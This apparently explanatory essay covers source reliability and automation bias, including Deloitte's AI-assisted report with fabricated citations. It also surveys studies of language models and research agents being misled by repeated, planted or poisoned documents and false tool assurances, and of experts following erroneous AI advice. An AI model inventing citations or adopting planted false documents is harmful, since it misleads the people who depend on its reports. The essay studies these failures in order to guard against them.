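In December 2024 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the rules and software behind its penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, including one that it cited on five pages. It also cited a journal article by Carolyn Adams that appears not to exist, and gave a real article by Terry Carney a false title. The report quoted two sentences from a federal judge that do not appear in the court's orders, and cited paragraph numbers that the orders don't have.

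Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, told news organisations that the report was full of fabricated references, according to Fortune (2025). On 22 August a journalist asked the department about the references. By then, Burton Crawford had confirmed that she never wrote the two books.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The client had approved an AI tool for analysing the software's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations", both of which it classed as publishing tasks. A language model asked to complete a citation may invent whatever is missing, and a false title in the correct format looks just like a real one.

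Deloitte has given two accounts of why its review failed. In the letter, from early September, it said that the team had been trained to check AI output against its sources, and that a review had corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Neither document shows whether anyone tried to find the cited works.

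The client's own review concentrated on form. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that, three days before the date of the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems with the footnotes and references, all of them broken links or badly placed page numbers.

Tracing the references would have been cheap. The draft had at least 138 footnotes, and checking them at five minutes each would have taken 11.5 hours, or about A$3,450 at an assumed A$300 an hour. The department later demanded back its final payment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to repay it. If tracing catches 90% of false references, it would have been worth the cost if the chance of losing that payment over them was above about 4%.

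After the journalist's questions, someone checked the references line by line. The released records mark each one as accurate or in need of review and list further mistakes, such as a parliamentary report credited to the wrong committee. Deloitte's chief risk officer also oversaw a full review, and the firm delivered a corrected version on 26 September.

Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. They may be sound despite the false references, because the review also drew on interviews, internal documents and the software itself. But the department had warned that the errors could undermine the credibility of the whole analysis. It also complained that Deloitte had not told it that AI had caused the errors. The firm's letter about the corrected version mentions a new passage disclosing the approved use of AI on the software's code, but no disclosure of the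 use that produced the false references.

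## Judging public information and where it came from

Tracing a citation shows that a source exists, but the source may still be wrong. In the supplier example, the press article is real and reports that the supplier has been paying its own vendors late. Before deciding how much weight to give the article, the purchasing director needs to know its provenance, the record of where the information came from and who passed it on. For example, the reporter may have taken the story from a press release by a single vendor that is disputing an invoice with the supplier.

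The director can then ask whether the source is usually right, whether this particular claim is likely to be true, and whether the report is independent of the others. The answers often differ. A careful trade magazine sometimes prints a false claim, a vendor with a grudge may be telling the truth, and five honest reporters may all have relied on the same vendor.

### Grading the source and the claim separately

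Intelligence services have long graded a source's reliability separately from the credibility of what it reports. British naval intelligence developed the best-known scale, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. Each report gets a letter for the source and a number for the claim.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
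| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

NATO's rules, as the researcher Valentina Dragos reproduces them, require graders to judge a source's reliability and a claim's credibility independently. A claim that flatly contradicts earlier reports gets a 5, even if it comes from an excellent source. A source nobody has used before gets an F, because a grader can judge reliability only from a track record.

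The director might give the trade magazine a B because its earlier stories proved accurate, and the late-payment claim a 3 because it is plausible but unconfirmed. The scale accounts for independence only in the rating of 1, which requires confirmation from another source. A grader who mistakes a second copy of the press release for confirmation would raise the rating from B3 to B1.

Graders have trouble choosing the letter and the number independently. In 1968 James Baker, James McKendry and Douglas Mace found that graders mostly gave matching pairs, such as A1, B2 or C3. If the number just follows the letter, it adds no information.

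The people who read the grades also interpret them inconsistently. In 1975 Michael Samet gave US Army captains reports with different grades and asked which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. He also asked what probability they attached to each grade. In about a third of cases, the captains' own probabilities did not support their choice of camp.

The manufacturer also can't use a B3 grade as a likelihood ratio in the odds calculation. To estimate that ratio, it would need to know how often B3 claims appear about suppliers that later fail and how often they appear about suppliers that survive.

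US intelligence rules rely more on written descriptions of sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, set nine requirements for good analysis in *Analytic Standards* (2015). The first is to describe the quality and credibility of sources. Under ODNI's more detailed *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source they can use and describe anything that affects its quality, such as its age, access to the facts, motives and possible deception. The directive also encourages analysts to summarise which sources matter most and which support or contradict each other. If a web page might change, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year.

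Under these rules, a memo about the supplier would cite the vendor's press release instead of the newspapers that repeated it, and would mention the disputed invoice. The rules now extend to newer material. Federal News Network reported that a standard signed in December 2024 sets out how agencies should cite public and commercial data, including services powered by AI.

Written standards leave room for judgement, and individual reviewers who score reports against them often disagree. Averaging the scores of at least three reviewers gives much more consistent results.

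### Five articles from one press release

Circular reporting happens when several reports appear to confirm each other but all come from the same original. Suppose five news sites rewrite the vendor's press release. If one article has a likelihood ratio of 2, it raises the chance of bankruptcy from the base rate of 10% to 18%. A director who treats all five as independent doubles the odds five times, multiplying them by 32, and gets 78%. The chance is still 18%, because the other four articles contain nothing new.

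An article adds evidence only if its reporter did more than rewrite the press release. If one of the five reporters phoned another vendor and heard the same complaint, that reporter's article should raise the estimate further.

Someone who reads all five articles has a fair chance of noticing that they contain the same quotation. A language model's summary can remove that clue by rewording the articles. It may link to all five but say only that "several outlets report late payments". A risk score that counts negative news stories hides even more, because the director sees only a number. One remedy is to have the model list whom each article quotes and when it was published, which makes a common origin much easier to spot.

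In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as where an invented company has its headquarters. Each table had an invented source. The models tended to choose a government agency's version over a newspaper's, and a newspaper's over that of a private individual or social media user. Repetition can also change a model's answer.

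When Schuster and colleagues showed the social media user's table twice, the ranking reversed and all 13 models favoured it over the government's. The shift averaged 30 percentage points. It was similar, at 34 points, when the two tables came from different users, but only 6 points when a single table carried both users' names. The models responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it.

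Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training and an instruction to consider credibility together reduced the effect by 79% in one small model. The models in this experiment had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so systems that reason may do better. Developers could also delete duplicates before the model receives them, but rewritten press releases are harder to detect than identical tables.

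### How search systems combine internal files with web pages

A chatbot that answers from documents usually works by retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model writes an answer based on those passages.

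If the system searches both the manufacturer's files and the web, it may give the model the analyst's note alongside a stranger's blog post. The search selects passages for their similarity to the question, which has little to do with whether they are true. Unless the developers label each passage with its author and date, the model may not have that information.

The passages often disagree. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a finding that 57% of web queries return contradictory paragraphs. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a figure of 25% from an earlier test, which found contradictions even when the question had only one clear meaning. It also cites research in which leading models often ignored such conflicts and answered overconfidently.

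Two documents can disagree without either being wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) sorts conflicts into types because they call for different answers. If the analyst's file gives the supplier's debt as $40 million and a web page gives $58 million, the figures may come from different years, in which case a good answer would report both with their dates. If both figures are for the same date, someone has to find out which is right.

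Developers often settle conflicts between sources with a fixed rule, such as following the retrieved text over what the model learned in training. *Don't Pick a Winner* objects that any such rule decides which source to trust before anyone has asked the question. Following retrieved text can produce errors that the model's training should have ruled out, as when a search engine told users in May 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce. But always trusting the training would work badly for questions about a small supplier, since models know much less about obscure subjects. If a manufacturer always trusted its own files over other sources, a two-year-old note from the analyst would override last week's court filing.

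### What sways a model when documents disagree

Without a fixed rule, models tend to follow the newest document. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tested them on invented cases in which written summaries, figures and the output of outside tools supported different conclusions. The models relied on recency more consistently than on explicit information about which source was reliable. They could also give too much weight to forecasts from outside tools, even when those forecasts contradicted direct evidence. A credit agency's forecast might therefore outweigh payment records in the manufacturer's own files.

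Recency is useful only if it is judged by the date of the information rather than the date of publication. A page published yesterday may quote accounts from two years ago, and a system that goes by the publication date will treat those accounts as current. ODNI requires analysts to point out when a source's information is much older than its publication date, and a company could ask the same of its developers.

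The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, although anyone can buy followers. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein found that a page's relevance to the question strongly influenced models, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people often take as signs of quality, made little difference.

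It made sense for these experiments to use mostly invented facts, because a model that already knows a public fact can answer correctly without comparing the documents. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point and proposes a test built on invented company facts, with correct documents mixed in among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. A manufacturer could build a similar test from its own files, using questions its staff can already answer.

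Links to sources help a reader check an answer only if the links are accurate. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from four AI assistants. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, in 31% of the answers. About 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information. For example, ChatGPT still named Francis as pope several weeks after his death. The assistants have improved since then, and news changes faster than most business facts, so these rates may not apply to a supplier review.

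### One false document among true records

People can also publish false material on purpose. *DRNOISE* (2026) measured how much damage a single false document does to research agents, AI systems that search repeatedly before they answer. One of its 100 questions was which supplier had a current safety certificate and had delivered all its March shipments on time. No single document contained the answer, but an agent could work it out in two ways from records such as vendor lists and delivery logs. The researchers left these true records in place and added a short trade-publication review that named a different supplier.

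The table shows results for the four models that did well without the false documents. The last column covers only questions that a model had answered correctly before.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Right answers replaced by the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% | 98% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% | 96% |
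| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% | 80% |

The agents often found true records that contradicted the false document but still repeated the document's answer. They also tended to stop searching sooner once they had found a ready-made answer. Telling them to verify claims reduced the problem but did not remove it.

*DRNOISE* shows mathematically why stopping early can ruin an otherwise perfect agent. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake once it has finished checking, but after reading the false answer it may give up before any of the remaining steps. If *s* is its chance of giving up at each step and disproving the false answer takes *m* steps, then

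chance of repeating the false answer = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If the agent has a 20% chance of giving up at each of five steps, it repeats the false answer 67% of the time. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops before using them.

The test is harder than most real searches because the false answer was always stated outright, while the agent had to piece the true one together from several records. On the open web, some page usually states the true answer too. When GPT-5.4 ran in a different research system, its accuracy fell by 48 points instead of 66, so the software around the model also affects accuracy. The results still apply fairly directly to a manufacturer whose evidence about a supplier is spread over invoices and delivery records, while a web page states a simple conclusion.

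### Mass-produced material on the open web

It is much less certain how often planted material reaches real users. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims spread by a large network of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. NewsGuard suspected that the network was publishing millions of articles mainly so that AI systems would absorb them.

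Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to the network's websites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. Part of the difference is probably due to the questions, since NewsGuard worded some as if the false claim were true and in others asked the chatbot to help spread it.

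Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cited these sites mostly when reliable sources had published little on the subject. If so, the amount of planted material matters less than the lack of reliable sources. A few false pages may have little effect on a well-known company because thousands of other pages discuss it. A small parts supplier may have only a dozen, so one invented review from a competitor could make up much of what a model finds.

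### False reassurance from another tool

A model may also accept information from other software too readily, particularly when that information is reassuring. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, October 2026) tested this by asking language models whether a piece of code had a security flaw and giving them notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a safety check was present, and others were false alarms that one was missing. The models could have disproved either kind by reading the code.

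False assurances did more harm than false alarms. One model found 75% of the real flaws when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same code. Four of seven other models lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and they raised the first model's accuracy on safe code from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

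Two of the first four models still found about as many flaws as before, partly because they called most code unsafe regardless of the notes. But across the seven further models, false assurances shifted verdicts towards "safe" more than false alarms shifted them towards "unsafe".

Liu and Gao also looked for a remedy. Rewording the instructions seemed to help at first, but not when they repeated the test on new code. They had more success when the model checked each note against the code in a separate step and was then shown which notes were wrong. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when it was given false assurances, without lowering its accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

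If the same pattern holds for business documents, a fraud-detection tool's "no problems found" needs more checking than its warnings. Someone would probably look at the accounts after a false warning about the supplier, but nobody would have a reason to after a false all-clear.

### When public information corrects the insiders

People with the best access to information can also accept false reassurance. The audit firm EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about ten years, while the *Financial Times* repeatedly published doubts about them. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator temporarily banned new bets against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

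That October the newspaper published internal documents suggesting that Wirecard had inflated its sales and profits. Wirecard then hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate, and KPMG could not confirm that much of the reported business was real. In June 2020 EY refused to approve the latest accounts because €1.9 billion was missing, and Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

A customer of Wirecard that trusted only audited accounts would have learned of the problem too late. The newspaper's articles about the company deserved more weight than an ordinary rumour because it had published documents that others could examine. But the case is famous because the journalists turned out to be right, so it cannot show how often press allegations are true.

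Forecasting tournaments provide a broader test, because researchers write the questions before anyone knows the answers. In 2015 Goldstein and colleagues compared forecasts of world events by Good Judgment Project volunteers, who used public information, with forecasts by US intelligence analysts, who also had secret information. The volunteers' combined forecasts were about 35% more accurate. In 2022 Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued that much of this advantage probably came from a better method of combining the forecasts. Even so, the secret information did not give the analysts a clear lead.

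Outside views are most useful when the insiders have all relied on the same account. If everyone at the manufacturer has heard from the supplier's finance director that a new loan is coming, another colleague's optimism adds almost no information. An outsider who has read only the court filings may know far less about the supplier, but can still tell the purchasing director that the supplier's bank has sued to recover the last loan.

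## Automation bias: experts following wrong advice

A court filing helps the purchasing director only if somebody acts on it. Suppose the credit analyst has the bank's lawsuit in her file but withdraws her warning because the manufacturer's risk model rates the supplier as low-risk. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means following automated advice, or failing to act because the system gave no warning, despite available evidence that the system is wrong.

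### Errors of commission and omission

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an early example from aviation. In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested pilots in a simulated engine fire. Some pilots used an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them did so, although their cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Of the pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

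Shutting down the wrong engine is an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. An error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert. A pilot makes one by not noticing that the autopilot has let the plane drift from its set altitude, even though the altimeter shows it. The analyst would make one if she never opened the supplier's file because the model had not flagged it. Errors of omission leave less evidence because nobody records the warnings a system failed to give.

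Jovchevski and colleagues count both errors as automation bias only if a person with the expertise for the role could have recognised information that contradicted the advice. An analyst who follows a wrong score when nothing contradicts it is not showing automation bias. If her employer gives her so many files that she has no time to check any of them, the workload is to blame.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, the analyst follows the score without reading the court filing. In the strong form, she reads the filing, sees that it points to bankruptcy and follows the score anyway. A reminder to read the filing could prevent the weak form but not the strong one.

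### Complacency, anchoring and reasonable reliance

Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that usually works. An analyst who has stopped reading supplier files is complacent even when every score is right. Her complacency becomes automation bias when she accepts a wrong score that the file would have shown to be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that complacency and the weak form of the bias largely overlap.

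Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have already seen, and it can happen even when they don't trust the source. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that a number from a spun wheel shifted people's estimates of an unrelated quantity. Similarly, an analyst who would have estimated a delivery delay at 20 weeks may say 15 after seeing a model's estimate of 12, even if she thinks the model is poor.

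Reasonable reliance means following a usually correct tool when nothing suggests it is wrong this time. It can lead to the same mistake as automation bias, so a wrong decision alone doesn't show which of the two caused it.

### Why following a better system can be rational

Some philosophers hold that people should adopt the verdicts of a more reliable authority outright. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out this view for AI systems before rejecting it. On this view, if a system is right more often than an expert, she will be right most often if she replaces her own reasons with its verdict, because any compromise gives weight to her less reliable judgement.

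Suppose the analyst correctly predicts whether a supplier will fail in 80 of 100 cases, the model in 90, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 100 suppliers.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 72 | 8 |
| Analyst wrong | 18 | 2 |

If the director knows only the two verdicts, the best rule is to follow the model every time. This corrects 18 of the analyst's mistakes but overturns 8 of her correct judgements. Because even the best rule introduces these errors, an experimenter who found that 8% of decisions had changed from right to wrong could not conclude from this alone that anybody was biased.

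The argument weakens once the director has more information than the two verdicts. A compromise between numerical estimates can be more accurate than the better source's estimate, as in the earlier example of the analyst's less precise estimate of the delivery delay. The model's 90% is also an average over all suppliers. If the analyst knows that the bank sued after the model's data ended, that average is weak evidence about this supplier.

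Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point with a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income will probably repay. An AI system rates the applicant high risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with such incomes, but follows the rating because the system has generally been accurate. They argue that this is biased even if the officer had little confidence in the original judgement.

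They are right about the loan officer, but their wider test for excessive trust, which is whether the resulting decisions were correct, is less convincing. By that test, the eight errors in the table would count against a director who had followed the best rule. The loan officer's decision was biased because of what the officer knew beforehand, and would have been just as biased if the applicant had later defaulted.

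Lange proposes that an expert should normally follow a system with a proven record but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, there are signs of systematic error, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the expert has evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. The bank's lawsuit would fall under the last.

Such exceptions work only if experts can recognise them. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that they often can't, because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so reject advice when they need it most. He proposes that decision-makers who know they make this mistake should commit in advance to following the AI. An analyst's feeling that a supplier is a special case would then be a poor reason to depart from the score. A dated court filing is a better reason, because someone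 else can check that it exists and that the model didn't have it.

Jovchevski and colleagues are concerned with justification as well as accuracy. They argue that people who make high-stakes decisions owe those affected a justification based on the facts of the case. A decision-maker who had seen evidence that the system was wrong cannot justify following it by saying that it is usually right. An organisation that keeps a human in the process to answer for each decision gains little if that person can only point to the system's record.

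### Physicians and radiologists with erroneous advice

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether doctors who knew about AI's weaknesses would still follow its mistakes. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's diagnostic recommendations alongside their usual references.

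The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians the original recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
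| Cases with the right top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These percentages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If the harm was limited to the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

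However, nobody in the trial worked without AI, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. A physician who ignored every wrong recommendation would still tend to score lower than a colleague who had received the correct diagnosis. Physicians did much worse with a flawed assistant than with a good one, but the trial can't show how much worse they did than they would have with no assistant.

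The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a more dramatic result from mammography, which has the same problem. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

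| Radiologists' experience | With a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is calculated from only the mammograms with a wrong suggestion, 12 for each radiologist, which is partly why the drop looks so much larger than in the Pakistani trial. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experience doesn't help in every field. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier's team in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

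Studies that also measure decisions made without AI confirm that wrong advice makes decisions worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below its level without AI. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot grow tenfold.

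*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that pooled earlier medical studies and found that wrong computer advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so if clinicians would be wrong in 20% of cases on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. The pooled effect is far smaller than the mammography figures suggest, although it comes from different tasks and older systems.

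### Pathologists who changed correct estimates

Rosbach and colleagues first recorded each expert's judgement without AI, so they could count the correct judgements that experts later abandoned. They recruited 28 pathology specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience. Each specialist estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated it again for the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

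The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The specialists' typical error still fell when they used the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with one. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because everybody did the unaided round first.

The researchers set a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true figure. The specialist moved to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates. This corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times.

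The paper's headline rate of automation bias, 7%, is 38 out of all 560 AI-assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right or the specialist was already wrong, and in those cases bad advice could not have overturned a correct judgement. The rate must have been higher among specialists who were initially right and then received wrong advice.

In the supplier example, following the model corrected more than twice as many judgements as it spoiled. The pathologists' changes spoiled 38 judgements and corrected 29, which suggests that they were poor at telling when to follow the AI, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Some changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because estimates of tumour cells vary a lot. No group repeated the task unaided, so it is unclear how often the pathologists' estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway.

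Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent. There were 19 in each set of 280 estimates, with and without a countdown. The wrong estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases that difference may not be reliable. There is firmer evidence that the specialists relied on the AI more when they had to hurry. Their average on a version of the weight-of-advice scale rose from 0.48 to 0.54.

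Rosbach and colleagues interpret this weight of about one half as anchoring. Giving the AI that much weight might also be sensible if its errors were independent of the specialists' and about as large. Better evidence for anchoring is that the specialists moved their estimates towards the AI's even when it was inaccurate, although by less. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, as did those who had felt sure of their unaided estimates.

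### Whether people correct a machine less than a colleague

People also follow bad advice from other people. To test whether they follow it more often when it comes from a machine, researchers have to give the same advice and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, either too harsh or too lenient, which the researchers attributed to a fellow teacher or to an AI. The teachers could then revise the score.

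When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective mark if they believed an AI had given it than if they believed a colleague had. For example, marks that were 10 points too low after a colleague's harsh score would be about 12 points too low after an AI's. When the score was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' belief that a harsh AI was more capable and responsible. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels and scores but not the teachers' beliefs. If the explanation is right, a risk model that often predicts bankruptcy may look more rigorous than one that rarely does, even if it is no more accurate.

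Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports on a study of more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers least likely to challenge a harsh AI score were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. A manufacturer might well choose people with these traits to supervise its risk model.

An AI label had a much larger effect in a 2024 experiment by Artur Klingbeil and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Participants in a game of trust saw how another player had behaved before and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated themselves when they had no advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert. The game did not require professional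 expertise.

### Evidence against a general bias

Other experiments have found no special deference to machines. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a prediction about each teacher, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that gave reason to doubt it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None showed that people followed the algorithm more than the expert.

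The researchers also looked for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment, where people were more likely to act on a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. The experiments are therefore evidence of selective adherence among the public, but they leave open whether officials are prone to it when there has been no recent scandal.

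Selective adherence can be invisible in an organisation's overall figures. Suppose an analyst who distrusts suppliers from one country accepts every high risk score for them but dismisses half of the high risk scores for others. She would follow the model about as often as her colleagues do, so only a comparison between groups of suppliers would reveal the problem.

Many experts also follow AI too little, as the Danish physicians did when they gave its results less weight than those of an equally accurate dipstick. According to Rosbach and colleagues, even the pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates. The same expert can reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next, so an organisation has to measure both errors.

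### Reviewers who reject correct suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured both kinds of mistake in 2,784 online workers, who were not experts. The workers checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Of the remaining seven, which counted towards the results, four were wrong and three were correct.

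The researchers calculated each worker's undercorrection rate, which is the share of the four wrong figures the worker accepted, and overcorrection rate, which is the share of the three right figures the worker rejected. About 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical caught more wrong figures and were more accurate overall, but they rejected more right figures.

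The sceptics' advantage in accuracy may depend on how often the AI was wrong. Suspicion helps when four suggestions in seven are false, but if the model were wrong only once in 50 times, the same people might do worse than their trusting colleagues, because they would have many more right figures to reject and few wrong ones to catch. The study also can't show that scepticism caused the better performance, since sceptical workers may have differed in other ways.

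Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to click "incorrect". The extra work led the first group to accept more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer right ones. They handled 68% of all figures correctly, compared with 66% for the second group, though a fuller statistical analysis found no difference in accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the figures and another could correct them, so that the extra work doesn't influence the judgement.

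Workers who first saw three wrong figures judged later figures much like workers who first saw three correct ones. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no clear difference, although higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

Knowledge mattered more, because a reminder to be careful doesn't help reviewers who can't recognise a wrong answer. Workers were right about 82% of the time when a figure contained a spelling error, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the time when it came from the wrong row or column. They were right only 31% of the time when they had to understand the accounting rules to see the mistake.

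### Judging a remedy by its effect on correct advice

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject more correct advice as well as more wrong advice.

Suppose the analyst reviews 100 yes-or-no predictions from a model and either accepts each one or decides the opposite. She normally accepts 95% of right predictions and rejects 40% of wrong ones. After a stern warning about AI errors, she accepts 90% of right predictions and rejects 70% of wrong ones.

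| Wrong predictions | Correct decisions without the warning | Correct decisions with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 89.5 | 88 |
| 50 of 100 | 67.5 | 80 |

The warning lowers the expert's accuracy when the model is wrong 10% of the time but raises it by 12.5 points when the model is wrong half the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warning helps only when more than about one prediction in seven is wrong. Experimenters need plenty of wrong advice to study automation bias, so their studies may make a remedy look better than it would be with an accurate model.

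If experts record their own judgement before they see an AI's advice, the advice cannot anchor that judgement, and the organisation has a record of what they thought. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they found it less useful.

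Deciding first therefore seems to protect wrong first impressions as well as right ones. It makes most sense when the expert's independent view is valuable, for example because she has evidence the model lacks. It took the veterinary radiologists no extra time, but it doesn't guarantee that experts will stand by a correct judgement. The pathologists' 38 reversals show this, though they had made their first estimates two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them.

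Warning people about a system's weaknesses in general terms can make them trust it more. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid more after learning why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. People may find an error easier to forgive when they understand its cause, or they may think they will be able to spot it.

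Warnings about particular cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each assessed six patient descriptions and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

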